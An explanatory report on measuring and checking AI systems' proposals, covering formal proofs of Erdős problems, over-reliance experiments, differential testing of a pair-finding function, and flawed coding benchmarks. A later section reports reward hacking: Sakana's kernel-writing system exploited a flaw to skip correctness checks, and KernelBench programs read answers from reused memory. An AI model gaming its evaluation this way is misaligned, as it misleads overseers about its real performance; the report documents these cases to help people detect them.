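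The eight old solutions add less to the model's reputation for discovery than the five new ones, but they may be more useful to someone who just wants a method that works. That user can look up the published proof, which mathematicians may have read for decades, instead of relying on the model's version.

*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) uses the same source of problems but removes wrong proofs before counting. It includes 68 conjectures, chosen for their difficulty and mathematical interest. A model had to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a proof assistant that checks every step of a proof written in a formal language. Each of five models had one attempt per conjecture, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours.

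GPT-6 Astra produced a verified proof within the budget for two of the 68 (3%), and the other four models solved none. The researchers left out another success because it cost $405 at the model's actual prices. With larger budgets and repeated attempts, GPT-6 Astra solved five of the 68, at a total cost of more than $220,000. It solved some of these every time and others only once in three attempts, so a single failure is weak evidence that the model can't solve a problem.

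A user who received one of these proofs could rely on it despite the model's 97% failure rate, because Lean had checked every step. Failed attempts produced no accepted proof. Two of the five results went against what Erdős had expected, and one of them disproved his 1931 conjecture about sums of whole numbers. On reputation alone, almost any mathematician would have trusted Erdős over a language model, but Lean's check meant that users didn't have to rely on reputation.

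Lean checks the formal statement it receives, which may not match the original problem. Adamczewski and Bloom describe an earlier search by Tsoukalas and colleagues through 353 formal statements of Erdős problems. The search settled nine statements from seven problems, but it unambiguously resolved only four of those problems. In other cases, the proof covered only part of the problem or a variant of it.

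Requiring a formal proof probably also lowers the success rate. A model may find a correct argument but exhaust its budget while translating it into Lean, particularly if Lean's library lacks the standard results that the argument needs. Mathematicians have spent decades on these conjectures, so a 3% success rate on them doesn't show how often a model is right about simpler problems, such as a formula for adding invoices.

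### Why public successes don't give a rate

People who hear mainly about successes may overestimate how often models succeed. Adamczewski and Bloom quote the mathematician Terence Tao: "Successes are announced and failures are not." If a thousand people try a model on open problems and ten succeed, the public may hear only about the ten. Even genuine results, such as the construction that Claude Opus 4.6 found for a problem of Donald Knuth's, therefore can't be used to estimate the success rate.

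*The Gold Rush in AI4Math* (Jin, Ke and Sui, 2026) examined mathematics papers posted between March and August 2026 whose authors disclosed using AI. Papers with substantive AI use contained 717 records of named open problems, and a model labelled 510 of them, or 71%, as fully resolved. The model relied on what the authors wrote, and nobody independently checked the mathematics for the study. This rate is more than twenty times GPT-6 Astra's on the 68 fixed conjectures, which is unsurprising because authors whose model makes no progress often have no paper to post.

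A solution announced as new may also turn out to have been published already. In October 2025, Kevin Weil, then a vice president at OpenAI, claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten previously unsolved Erdős problems. The model had found existing papers containing the solutions (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Thomas Bloom, who maintains the online database of Erdős problems, called the claim "a dramatic misrepresentation", and Weil deleted it.

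The confusion came partly from the word "open". *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025) explains that "open" roughly means that at least one professional mathematician searched the internet for a published solution and didn't find one. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 Pro produced proofs of several Erdős problems in January 2026, but that one of the problems credited to AI that month had already appeared in a 2012 Chinese selection test for the International Mathematical Olympiad.

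*Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (Jenne, Brown and colleagues, 2026) avoids the bias towards announced successes by using a random sample of 200 conjectures from recent papers. GPT models tried to resolve them in up to three rounds, with stronger models trying the ones that were still unresolved. The models offered solutions to 125 conjectures, of which 70 were counterexamples and 55 were proofs. The researchers did not ask experts to verify these solutions, so the study gives the number of proposals, which was missing from the count of 13 in 700, but not the number that were right.

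They did ask a new instance of the same model to review each solution, and 84% passed. The reviewer may share the blind spots of the model that wrote the solution, so the pass rate may differ from the share of solutions that are correct. Some of the counterexamples also relied on loose wording. One used the trivial group, which has a single element, and another was a graph with a single point. In such cases, the people who posed the conjecture had probably meant to exclude the example and forgotten to say so. The model's answer would then be correct for the conjecture as written but useless for the one they intended.

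### Accepted changes in code

In software, a model's suggestions are often judged by whether developers accept them. A team can count how many of an AI reviewer's comments its developers marked as valid, or how many changes written by a coding agent (a model that edits and runs code on its own) they merged into the program. These figures are easy to collect, but they measure acceptance, not whether the model was right. If a developer accepts a wrong comment, it counts as a success for the AI reviewer even though the developer over-relied on it.

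In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, 78% of the advice that participants accepted was correct, as was 68% of the advice they rejected. Acceptance can therefore be a weak sign that advice is correct.

Acceptance rates can also understate how often the model is right. A developer may reject a correct comment because the problem is trivial or a colleague has already fixed it, or turn down a sound change because it arrived the day before a release. If 60% of changes are merged, the error rate could therefore be above or below 40%.

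The problem is clearest in changes meant to make a program faster, because the developer can test both whether the new code produces the same results as the old code and whether it runs faster on the user's actual data. If the agent supplies before-and-after timings, the developer can repeat them. If it only explains why the new code should be faster, a merge shows that the developer found the explanation convincing. Passing tests are evidence that the results are the same, though the tests may have defects, but they usually don't measure speed.

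A useful error rate for code would require testing a random sample of proposals, including those that developers rejected, against ground truth and counting the failures. Testing a performance change would mean comparing its outputs with the original code's and timing both. Checking a comment that reports a bug would mean finding an input that triggers the bug or showing that none exists.

### Which proposals have a known error rate

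A proof that Lean has accepted is almost never wrong for the exact statement it proves. It is much less certain how often such statements fail to match what the user meant. For informal proofs of research problems, First Proof provides expert verdicts on named systems, but the figures are rough because it covers only ten problems at a time, and they are soon out of date because new models appear every few months.

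Merge rates and benchmark scores usually don't show users how often a model is right when it tells a competent programmer to abandon a method that already works. A benchmark can estimate how often the model produces working code, but only for the tasks in the benchmark. Some claims, such as that a method is simpler or easier to maintain, may not have an agreed correct answer until the user sets the criteria.

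A user or a team can measure how often the model is right when it contradicts them, without knowing m or u or assuming that errors are independent, by recording each contradiction and testing the model's proposal. If 21 of 30 proposals are right, the estimate is 70%, with a plausible range of about 51% to 85%. The 30 have to be consecutive or chosen at random, because a record of only the suspicious proposals would underestimate the rate. The estimate also applies only to similar work, so 30 proposals about database queries are little help in judging one about a proof.

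## How people decide whether to check

A user who knows roughly how often a model's proposals are right can work out how much time a check is worth. Let p be the probability that the proposal is right, L the loss from adopting a wrong proposal without noticing, and d the probability that the check catches an error if there is one. A user who accepts the proposal unchecked loses (1 − p)L on average. A user who checks it pays the cost of the check, c, and still loses (1 − p)(1 − d)L on average to errors that the check misses. Checking is therefore the cheaper choice when

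c < (1 − p) · d · L

Suppose a wrong method for the hundred invoices would mean five hours of correcting bills, and the check catches 80% of errors. If the proposal has a 90% chance of being right, the check is worth up to 24 minutes (0.1 × 0.8 × 300). If the same model is contradicting a user who is right 80% of the time, its chance of being right falls to 69% by the formula for disagreements, and the check is worth up to about 74 minutes.

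Each check that a proposal passes makes the next one less valuable. In the 90% case, passing the check reduces the chance of an error from 10% to about 2%. A second check that catches 80% of the remaining errors would then save only about five minutes on average. It makes sense to start with checks that catch many errors with little effort, such as trying n = 4, and to stop when the next check would take more time than it is likely to save.

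### What the rule leaves out

Catching an error saves only part of L, because the user still has to repair the proposal or find another method. If that takes an hour, the check in the 90% case is worth 19 minutes instead of 24. If the check also wrongly fails 5% of correct proposals, and each false alarm wastes an hour, its value falls by almost three more minutes.

The rule compares checking with accepting, but the user can also ignore the proposal. Suppose the old method works and the new one would save only ten minutes. With a 90% chance of saving that time, the average gain is nine minutes. A ten-minute check satisfies the rule, but the user would spend those ten minutes and lose another six on average to errors the check missed, so they would do better to keep the old method. If the new method would save an hour, the same check is easily worth doing.

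Other people may bear some of the loss. Customers who receive wrong bills lose time and perhaps money, so a user who counts only their own five hours will check too little.

Users rarely know p, d or L precisely, but a rough guess is often enough. Trying n = 4 takes about a minute, so it would be worth doing even if the estimate of 24 minutes were ten times too high. The most dangerous mistake is probably to overestimate d. A user may believe that rereading a fluent explanation catches 80% of errors when it catches 10%, which makes rereading worth only three minutes.

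### Five experiments with mazes

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023) tested whether people weigh mental effort against benefits in this way. The researchers borrowed the idea from behavioural economics, which treats mental effort as something people try to limit. Participants had to find the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI system that was sometimes wrong. They could accept its answer, solve the maze alone, or verify the answer, in some conditions with the help of an explanation.

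In many earlier experiments, people who saw an explanation with an AI system's answer accepted wrong answers just as often as people who saw only the answer. Vasconcelos and colleagues suspected this was because checking the explanation took about as much work as doing the task. In one of those experiments, people estimated the calories in a photograph of a meal, and the explanation listed an estimate for each ingredient. Judging every ingredient takes roughly as much effort as judging the meal, so the explanation gave people no easier way to catch a mistake.

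The researchers used mazes so that they could vary each kind of effort separately. They report 731 participants across five studies, but their counts for the individual studies add up to more.

The first study varied the difficulty of the maze. On easy mazes, explanations made no difference to over-reliance, as in the earlier experiments, but they reduced it on harder ones, where solving the maze alone took much more work than checking the explanation. In the next two studies, over-reliance fell further when the explanations were easier to follow. In the fourth, participants accepted fewer wrong answers when a correct answer earned them more money. The last study measured how much money an explanation was worth to people. They valued explanations more when the explanations were easy to understand and when the task was hard.

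People therefore responded to c and L in the direction that the rule predicts, but that doesn't mean they checked as much as they should have. Someone who checks 1% of the time when little is at stake and 2% of the time when a lot is at stake also responds in that direction.

Designers can also make it harder to accept answers carelessly. Vasconcelos and colleagues describe an earlier study that did this, for example by making people wait before seeing the AI system's explanation. Over-reliance fell, but people also accepted less of the correct advice, so their decisions were no better overall. In a maze task, an explanation that is easy to check can help people tell right answers from wrong ones, which a delay alone can't do.

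### Difficulty that effort doesn't remove

A later experiment seems to contradict the maze results. In *You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer*, Zhang, Buchner and colleagues (2024) found that explanations reduced over-reliance when decisions were easy but not when they were hard.

In one study, 200 participants read short biographies and decided whether each person was a teacher, professor, physician, surgeon or psychologist. An AI system suggested an answer, and about half also saw highlights on the words that most influenced its suggestion. The system was right on 14 of the 19 biographies that counted. The researchers didn't tell participants how accurate the system was or whether their own answers were correct.

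The researchers measured difficulty by how much people agreed when they classified the biographies without the system. About 92% of people chose the same profession for the easiest biography, while about 47% chose the most common answer for the hardest.

Participants accepted more wrong suggestions as the decisions became harder. On easy biographies, those who saw the highlights accepted fewer wrong suggestions than those who didn't. This advantage shrank as difficulty increased, and on the hardest biographies the group with highlights accepted slightly more. The effect of highlights varied significantly with difficulty for acceptance of wrong suggestions (p = 0.039) but not for accuracy (p = 0.118), so the evidence that highlights do harm on hard decisions is weak.

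The two studies are compatible because they use "difficult" in different senses, as Zhang and colleagues point out. A complicated maze takes more effort than a simple one, but anyone who makes the effort will find one clear solution. The biographies all took about the same effort to read, but the hard ones were ambiguous, so several professions remained plausible however long a participant thought.

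An explanation for a complicated maze lowers c and leaves d high, because following a marked path shows whether it leads to the exit. An ambiguous biography keeps d low. A participant who can't tell whether the text describes a surgeon or a physician learns little from seeing that the system gave weight to the word "hospital", because they have nothing to compare the system's answer with.

A proposed method can be hard to check because the work is tedious or because the answer stays uncertain even after a lot of work. Adding a hundred numbers is tedious but settles the total, so a shortcut such as a proof by induction makes the check much quicker. A user may read a rewritten program for hours and still not know whether it will be easier to maintain, and the model's explanation of why it is better won't help much. The user could instead make a typical change, such as adding a discount, to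 both versions and see which takes longer.

Both studies tested fairly simple explanations, such as word highlights from a small text classifier. Language models instead write paragraphs of argument, which may persuade people more without being easier to check.

### What people learn from an assistant's record

People who can't check a proposal directly may still know how often the assistant has been right. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested how people use such a record.

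In their third experiment, 420 university students each answered 30 two-choice questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic, and rated their confidence in each answer. The students were not allowed to look anything up. They then discussed five of the questions with an assistant, for up to five minutes each, and answered them again. Instead of the conversation, some groups got a one-line hint that named an answer.

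The assistant was GPT-4.5, and the researchers told it which answer to argue for. On the first four questions, it always argued for the correct answer with some students and always for the wrong answer with others. The researchers allowed it to make false statements. Half of the students saw the correct answer after each question, and the other half never saw it.

The fifth question was the one each student had answered correctly with the most confidence, which averaged 95%. The assistant always argued for the wrong answer on this question. The table shows how many students it talked out of the right answer.

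| | Assistant right on the first four | Assistant wrong on the first four |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation, with feedback | 67% | 21% |
| Conversation, no feedback | 38% | 48% |
| One-line hint, with feedback | 25% | 6% |
| One-line hint, no feedback | 19% | 16% |

With feedback, students followed the assistant with the good record far more often than the one with the bad record. Without feedback, the record made no detectable difference, and the gap between 38% and 48% could easily be due to chance, since each of those groups had only about 50 people.

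Feedback gave students an estimate of p, which was useful to those with the bad assistant. It didn't help those with the good assistant, two-thirds of whom gave up a correct answer they had been almost sure of on the fifth question. The researchers had chosen the first four questions so that each student had been confidently right about two and confidently wrong about the other two. Students with feedback had learned that their own confident answers were right half the time and the assistant's were right every time. Deferring was sensible on that evidence, and only checking the fifth question itself could have exposed the assistant's error.

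Students also did worse when they knew less about the question themselves. In Jones and colleagues' first experiment, the final question was one the student had been unsure about. After feedback had shown the assistant to be wrong four times out of four, 61% of students still followed it, even though they rated its reliability at 2.5 out of 7 on average. In the second experiment, which had no feedback, about 90% followed the assistant whatever its record.

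People seem to start with a lot of trust and lose it when they see errors. In the fourth experiment, which used GPT-5 and adults recruited online, participants sided with the assistant in 83% of their first disagreements with it, before it had a track record, compared with 50% for human advisers. Participants who rated themselves as more expert in a subject were no harder to persuade, at least in the first three experiments, while those who reported enjoying effortful thinking were slightly harder.

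These figures don't show how often ordinary assistants mislead people. The researchers told the assistant to persuade, whereas an ordinary assistant usually makes mistakes unintentionally and may back down when a user objects. Participants also earned nothing extra for correct answers, and the maze results suggest they would have been more careful if they had.

How quickly users learn how often a model is right depends on how soon they can see whether its answers worked. A programmer who runs each proposal on data with known results finds out quickly, but one who asks which database design will hold up best over five years may have to wait five years and will be using a different model by then.

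### Wrong advice in place of "I don't know"

A user who can't check a proposal or judge it from experience can also admit that they don't know. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) found that people rarely do this once an AI system offers an answer.

In five experiments, 3,132 participants answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. They could decline any question. The researchers chose details that the language model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, almost always got wrong, so that following its advice would usually be a mistake. Some other models, such as GPT-5.5, often answered all but the hardest question correctly, so the experiments show how people respond to wrong advice rather than how often models give it.

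In the first experiment, people without access to the model declined to answer 36% of the questions, while those who could consult it declined 6%. In a repeat with prepared wrong answers, the rates were 44% and 3%.

The other three experiments added paid conditions, in which participants earned $0.10 for a correct answer, lost $0.10 for a wrong one and got nothing for declining. In the third and fourth experiments, these participants got a reminder of the payments before every question. In the third, participants could ask for the advice, and in the fourth it appeared automatically.

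| | Declined, unpaid | Declined, paid | Correct, unpaid | Correct, paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third experiment, no advice | 32% | 41% | 28% | 27% |
| Third experiment, advice on request | 2% | 8% | 11% | 16% |
| Fourth experiment, no advice | 35% | 39% | 27% | 27% |
| Fourth experiment, automatic advice | 1% | 7% | 7% | 14% |

Payment made people more careful with the advice. In the third experiment, paid participants asked for it on 4.5 of the six questions instead of 5.3, and were right more often. But they still declined far less, and were right far less often, than people who had no advice. If both percentages refer to all six questions, the paid participants lost about 36 cents on average with advice and about 3 cents without it.

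Marcoccia and colleagues predicted that advice would weaken the effect of payment on how often people declined, but found no evidence of this. Payment and advice acted more or less separately. In the second experiment, where participants heard about the payment only once, payment had no clear effect on how often they declined, though it improved accuracy.

The second experiment also asked people to rate their confidence from 0 to 100. Without payment, the average was 30 for those without advice and 76 for those who could get it. The advice therefore reduced the uncertainty that might have led people to check. The researchers didn't record whether anyone looked up the answers elsewhere, so some people who rejected the advice may have checked it and others may have trusted their memory.

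The stakes were only ten cents, and larger ones might have had more effect. A programmer choosing a method for billing software has more to lose. They can also keep the old method until they have time to test the new one, which is much like declining.

### Keeping a wrong answer against correct advice

People also reject good advice, as the student who misunderstood overfitting did. Jones and colleagues pooled conversations from their experiments to estimate how often this happens when people can't tell from the assistant's record whether it is right this time. Among people who started with the wrong answer, an estimated 17% of those who were 50% confident and 23% of those who were 90% confident kept that answer despite a correct argument.

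Confidence did more to protect people who started with the right answer. The assistant persuaded an estimated 82% of those who were 50% confident to switch to the wrong answer, and 60% of those who were 90% confident. So participants were somewhat better than chance at telling good arguments from bad ones, but only when they already felt sure. But confidence was a poor guide to accuracy, since 45% of the answers people gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong. The researchers had picked questions that people tend to get wrong, so confidence is probably more reliable in everyday work.

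Students dismissed correct answers much more often when they came without an argument. In the third experiment, some students without feedback received a one-line hint that contradicted one of their confident answers. They switched in only 25% of cases when the hint was right and they were wrong, and in 32% when the hint was wrong and they were right. With a conversation, students switched in 81% of cases when the advice was correct and 48% when it was wrong. A model that only states that another method is better may thus leave many users with the worse method. Giving reasons persuades more of them, but it also persuades people of falsehoods about half the time, so users need reasons they can test.

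Older research found that people were more generally reluctant to take advice from others. Marcoccia and colleagues cite a 2006 review in which people typically moved about a third of the way towards an adviser's estimate, although averaging the two estimates would have been more accurate. The participants who saw AI advice about films did nearly the opposite. This may be because they had no opinion to defend, since few people have firm views on details such as the colour of a cartoon turtle. A programmer who has spent a week on a method does have an opinion to defend, and may behave more like the people in the older studies.

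### What programmers report doing

Outside the laboratory, users choose their own checks. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty, 2026) analyses 527 accounts from researchers who write code, nearly all of them in the United States. In a survey in summer 2025, each person described one recent task they had used an AI tool for and how they had decided whether the result was acceptable.

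Of the 506 accounts with enough detail to classify, 52.8% mentioned running the code, 22.5% inspecting its output, 19.4% reading the code and 16.2% looking at a plot. These shares overlap because many people mentioned more than one check. Only 7.5% mentioned comparing the result with a known one, such as a published figure. Automated tests appeared in 3% of the accounts and review by another person in 2%.

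People may have left out checks they thought too obvious to mention. The researchers also counted "I tested it" as running the code unless the person clearly meant an automated test, so the 3% figure for automated tests may be a little low. Most of the accounts are about code the person had asked for, though some people asked the tool to recommend a method, such as a way to find clusters in data.

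Running code takes little effort and exposes crashes, but it can easily miss a plausible wrong total. If a run catches 30% of errors, a proposal with a 90% chance of being right has a 93% chance after a clean run. For debugging tasks, 31 of 88 people reported running the code and doing nothing else to check it. That may be enough if the only problem was an error message, but the message can disappear while the results stay wrong.

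Some people found informative checks that took little effort. One made two small data files for which the right answer was obvious and ran the code on them. Another checked a statistical analysis on a small dataset with a known result. But one researcher wrote that as a program became longer and more complicated, they read it less and more often just ran it to see what happened. A longer program takes more work to read, but it also has more places where an error can go unnoticed.

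The researchers also asked how confident people were in their ability to evaluate the tool's output. This confidence was not reliably related to which checks people reported or how many. Its correlation with the number of checks was 0.05, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. It correlated more strongly with people's confidence in the tool (0.33) and their confidence that they could have done the task alone (0.30). So when users feel they have checked enough, that feeling is weak evidence that they have.

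Beginners and experts reported much the same checks, although beginners were probably less able to recognise a wrong result. However, people with less than about four years of programming experience tended to trust the tool more than themselves, while more experienced people tended to trust themselves more.

Company programmers describe a similar gap between trust and checking. In Sonar's *State of Code Developer Survey report*, which covers more than 1,100 developers at businesses, 96% said they did not fully trust AI-generated code, but only 48% said they always checked it before committing it (adding it to the project's shared record of changes). Sonar sells code-checking tools, so it benefits if readers find these numbers alarming. Developers who don't always check may still check most of their changes, so the survey doesn't support the headline claim in ITPro's *So much for 'trust but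 verify'* that nearly half of developers don't check AI-generated code.

Under the cost rule, it may not make sense to check every change. L is small for a prototype that the developer will throw away next week. Checking may also take a lot of effort, since 38% of the developers told Sonar that AI-generated code takes more effort to review than code from colleagues. But 73% said they used AI for software that customers use, where an error can do far more harm. The published figures don't show how much of the unchecked code went into such software.

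## Checking a proposed method in code

Few of the researchers who described how they checked AI-written code said they had compared its results with known ones. A user who already has a slow program that works can run it on as many inputs as they like and check the proposed program's results against its output.

Suppose a company receives a payment and wants to know whether it covers exactly two of a customer's unpaid invoices. The general problem is to determine whether a list contains two different entries that add up to a target. The user's program does this with a double loop, which adds each entry to every later entry and compares the sum with the target. In a list of 10,000 entries, the first has 9,999 later entries, the second has 9,998, and so on, so if no pair matches, the program checks 10,000 × 9,999 / 2 = 49,995,000 pairs.

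The model proposes a hash set, a collection that a program can search in about the same short time however many numbers it holds. The new program goes through the list once. For each entry, it looks among the earlier entries for the number that would complete the target:

```python
def has_pair(entries, target):
    earlier = set()
    for x in entries:
        if target - x in earlier:
            return True
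        earlier.add(x)
    return False
```

For 10,000 entries, this takes at most 10,000 searches. Given the list [4, 1] and the target 8, the program first looks for another 4 to go with the 4, but the set is empty. It then looks for a 7 to go with the 1, finds only the 4, and correctly answers no.

A faulty version puts the whole list into the set before the loop starts. Given [4, 1] and 8, it checks the set for a 4, finds the same 4 it started from, and wrongly returns true. The code is almost the same as the correct version and looks just as sensible.

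### Running both programs on the same lists

Differential testing means running two programs on the same inputs to find inputs on which they disagree. The user writes a short script that repeatedly generates a random list and target, runs both programs and stops when the answers differ. Suppose it stops at [7, 4, 9] with a target of 8. The user can then remove entries one at a time, as long as the programs still disagree, until only [4] is left. A list with one entry can't contain a pair, so the proposed program must be wrong.

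This bug is much easier to find with short lists than with long ones. The table shows how often the faulty version gives a wrong answer when the entries are random whole numbers from 1 to 10 and the target is 10.

| Entries in the list | Share of lists with a wrong answer |
|---|---|
| 3 | 21.9% |
| 5 | 18.1% |
| 10 | 2.3% |
| 20 | 0.006% |
| 50 | about 1 in 7 trillion |

The faulty version is wrong only if the list contains exactly one 5 and no real pair. A long list nearly always contains a real pair, such as a 3 and a 7, so both programs answer yes. A user who tried only a file of several thousand invoices would probably see the programs agree every time, but the faulty one can give a wrong answer for a customer with two unpaid invoices.

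The range of the numbers matters too. With three entries between 1 and a million and a target of a million, only about 3 lists in a million contain the 500,000 that triggers the bug. A small range makes such coincidences common. It can also let the user test every case instead of relying on random ones. With entries from 1 to 5, there are only 7,020 ways to combine a list of one to four entries with a target from 2 to 10.

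When the programs disagree, the old one may be wrong, so the user has to work out the right answer by hand. Both can also be right if they return the matching pair instead of yes or no. For [1, 2, 6, 7] and a target of 8, the double loop returns 1 and 7, while the hash set returns 2 and 6. The script then has to check that each pair comes from two different positions and adds up to the target, rather than that the pairs are the same.

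Both programs can also return the same wrong answer. Most programming languages store decimals such as 0.1 only approximately. Given [0.1, 0.2] and a target of 0.3, the double loop gets a sum slightly above 0.3 and returns no. The hash set version subtracts 0.2 from 0.3, gets slightly less than 0.1 and also returns no. Comparing the programs on this input would not reveal the error, which can be avoided by storing amounts in whole pence.

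Differential testing therefore checks only the first of the three claims implied by "better", that the method gives correct results. The check is only as reliable as the old program, and it gives no evidence that the user needs to match payments to pairs of invoices.

### How many random tests are enough

Let q be the share of test inputs on which the proposed program is wrong, and let n be the number of random tests. Each test misses the bug with probability 1 − q. If the tests are independent, all of them miss it with probability (1 − q)ⁿ, so the chance of catching the bug at least once is

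1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

With 300 tests, a user has about a 95% chance of catching a bug that affects 1% of inputs, but only about a 3% chance of catching one that affects 0.01%. A 95% chance of catching a bug that affects a fraction q of inputs takes about 3/q tests, which is 30,000 for the rarer bug. A computer can usually run that many tests on short lists in about a second.

Changing the inputs is often better than running more tests. Twenty random lists of three entries from the table have a 99% chance of exposing the faulty version, while 300 lists of twenty entries have less than a 2% chance.

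If 300 tests find nothing, the user has fairly good evidence against bugs that affect more than 1% of such inputs. But a bug that affects 0.5% of them has a 22% chance of going undetected. If the company then runs the program on 10,000 similar lists, it will get about 50 wrong answers. If the real lists differ from the test lists, the share of wrong answers may be much higher or lower.

### Properties and types

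A user without an old program can still test properties, which are statements that must hold for every input. For example, shuffling the list should never change the answer, and neither should adding 1 to every entry and 2 to the target. Adding an entry should never turn a yes into a no. Tools for property-based testing generate hundreds of random inputs and report any that break a property.

The faulty program passes all three tests because it correctly solves a different problem, in which an entry may pair with itself, and the tested properties hold for that problem too. The user needs a property that holds for the intended problem but not for this one, such as that a list with one entry never contains a pair. The faulty program violates that property whenever the target is twice the entry. To find such properties, the user can think of plausible misreadings of the task and look for inputs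 where each would give a different answer.

A type checker examines code without running it to confirm that each operation receives the kind of data it expects. It can catch a program that reads the target as the text "8" rather than the number 8. If the user defines pounds and pence as separate types, it can also reject code that adds one to the other. Unlike a test, a type check covers every possible input, but it catches only the mistakes that the types rule out. The faulty program uses the same types as the correct one, so it passes.

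Properties and types both help to check that the results are correct. Neither tells the user whether the new method is faster.

### Timing the two methods

To test whether the new method is faster than the old one, the user has to time both on realistic data. If the double loop examines 20 million pairs a second, it takes about 2.5 seconds to check 10,000 entries with no match. That is too slow for a web page but fine for a monthly report. A customer with five invoices has only ten pairs, and both programs finish too quickly for anyone to notice a difference, so the user can't measure speed with the short lists that are best for finding the bug.

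The double loop also stops when it finds a match, so if the first two entries match, it does only one addition, however long the list is. A fair comparison therefore needs the company's actual mix of matches and failures. The user should also time the whole job, because if matching takes 5% of the billing run, even an instant method can't shorten the run by more than 5%.

A speed test also means little if nobody checks that the program's results are correct. In February 2025, the Japanese company Sakana AI announced the "AI CUDA Engineer", which used language models to write and improve small programs for Nvidia's graphics processors. The company claimed that these ran 10 to 100 times faster than ordinary code in PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning toolkit. *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025) reports that outside analysts could not reproduce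 the speed-ups. Sakana then acknowledged that its system had found a flaw in the evaluation code that let it avoid the correctness check in a number of cases. *Import AI 401* (Clark, 2025) reports that a Twitter user who examined some of the programs had pointed out the flaw.

Sakana's system created many variants of a program and kept the fastest. Skipping the calculation makes a program faster, so once a variant that skipped it passed the correctness check, the search was likely to favour it. Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* lists similar tricks in a benchmark for the same kind of code. Some programs did nothing and passed because the evaluation read its answer from reused memory. In others, the model wrote the required code but never called it and used a simpler method instead.

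These are cases of reward hacking, in which a system raises its score without doing the job the score is supposed to measure. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* studies the problem by testing programs on real tasks that the models could not use while improving the programs. A user can do the same on a small scale by testing the program on a few lists the model has never seen. It also helps to compare the answers in the same run that times the programs, and to use a new list each time so that a program can't reuse an old answer.

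A rough lower limit on running time can reveal the most extreme false claims. A program must read every entry to be sure that a list contains no pair. If the new program appears to take less time than the computer needs to read 10,000 numbers, the measurement is almost certainly wrong.

### Reading the change and proving it

The user can also read the new code, and it helps to do so with a specific question in mind, which here is what the set contains when the program searches it. In the correct version, the set contains only earlier entries, so an entry can never match itself, but in the faulty version it contains the whole list. Asking this question can reveal in a few seconds a bug that the user may well miss when checking only whether the code looks reasonable.

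Reading the code provides some evidence about all three claims, but doesn't settle any of them for certain. For example, a reader may notice that the code includes cancelled invoices, or that a "simpler" method is longer than the old one. But models can produce far more code than a person can read closely.

Formal verification replaces this informal reasoning with a proof that the code meets a precise specification, and a proof assistant such as Lean checks the proof. For the hash set, the specification is that the program returns true exactly when two different positions in the list hold numbers that add up to the target. The proof shows that before each step of the loop, the set contains exactly the earlier entries and no two of them add up to the target.

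Both facts hold at the start, when there are no earlier entries. Suppose they hold when the program reaches an entry x. If the set contains the target minus x, then x and an earlier entry add up to the target, so "yes" is the right answer. If it doesn't, x and any earlier entry don't add up to the target, and both facts still hold for the next step after the program adds x to the set. If the program reaches the end of the list, no two entries add up to the target, so "no" is the right answer.

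The proof fails for the faulty version at the first fact, because the set also contains x itself and all the later entries. A verified program meets its specification for every list, including those random tests would almost never produce. But the specification can be wrong, like any formal statement in Lean. If the user forgot to require that the two positions be different, the faulty version would pass. Formal verification also does not test the claims about usefulness and speed, and it usually takes far more work than running 30,000 random tests.

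### Tests that give the wrong verdict

Many users rely on an existing test suite instead of writing their own checks, but those tests can be wrong. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of SWE-bench Verified, one of the benchmarks that Wu and colleagues used. The benchmark's 500 problems come from open-source projects, and the model doesn't see the tests. Three experts had independently reviewed each problem before it was included.

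OpenAI audited the 138 problems that o3, one of its older models, did not consistently solve in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in the tests or the description of 82 of them (59.4%). In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details of the solution that a correct program doesn't need. For example, the tests for one problem required a function called `get_annotation`, which the description never mentions, so many correct solutions failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description didn't ask for.

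A test for the pair-finding program that accepts only 1 and 7 for the list [1, 2, 6, 7] would reject a program that correctly returns 2 and 6. When a proposed method fails an existing test, the user should read the test before rejecting the method.

The 59.4% figure doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose problems that its model often failed, and flawed tests are one reason for failing. If every other problem were sound, the 82 flawed ones would make up about 16% of the 500. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, but OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* later estimated that about 30% of that benchmark's tasks were also broken.

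A model can also pass a flawed test because it has memorized the published solution. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. For one of them, the tests required a setting called `edit_only` that the description didn't mention, and the model recalled it in its written reasoning from a later version of the software. Checking a method against a user's private program is more reliable in this respect, since the model has probably never seen that program.

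Tests can also make the opposite error and accept code that a project's maintainers, the people responsible for it, would reject. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects reviewed 296 fixes written by AI models, 265 of which had passed the tests. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, didn't tell the maintainers whether a person or a model had written each fix.

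The maintainers also reviewed 47 fixes that people had written and the projects had accepted. They approved only 68% of these, so METR divided each model's approval rate by 68%; a rate of 34% would become a score of 50%. After this adjustment, the models scored about 24 percentage points lower with the maintainers than with the automated tests. METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the models' fixes that pass the tests.

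Some rejections were about style or the project's coding standards. In other cases, the maintainers judged that the fix broke other code or didn't solve the reported problem, even though it had passed the tests. The maintainers couldn't run the projects' usual automated checks, so some of these judgements may be wrong. The models also had only one attempt, whereas a human developer would normally revise the work after getting comments. METR thinks better instructions could fix many of the problems. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025.

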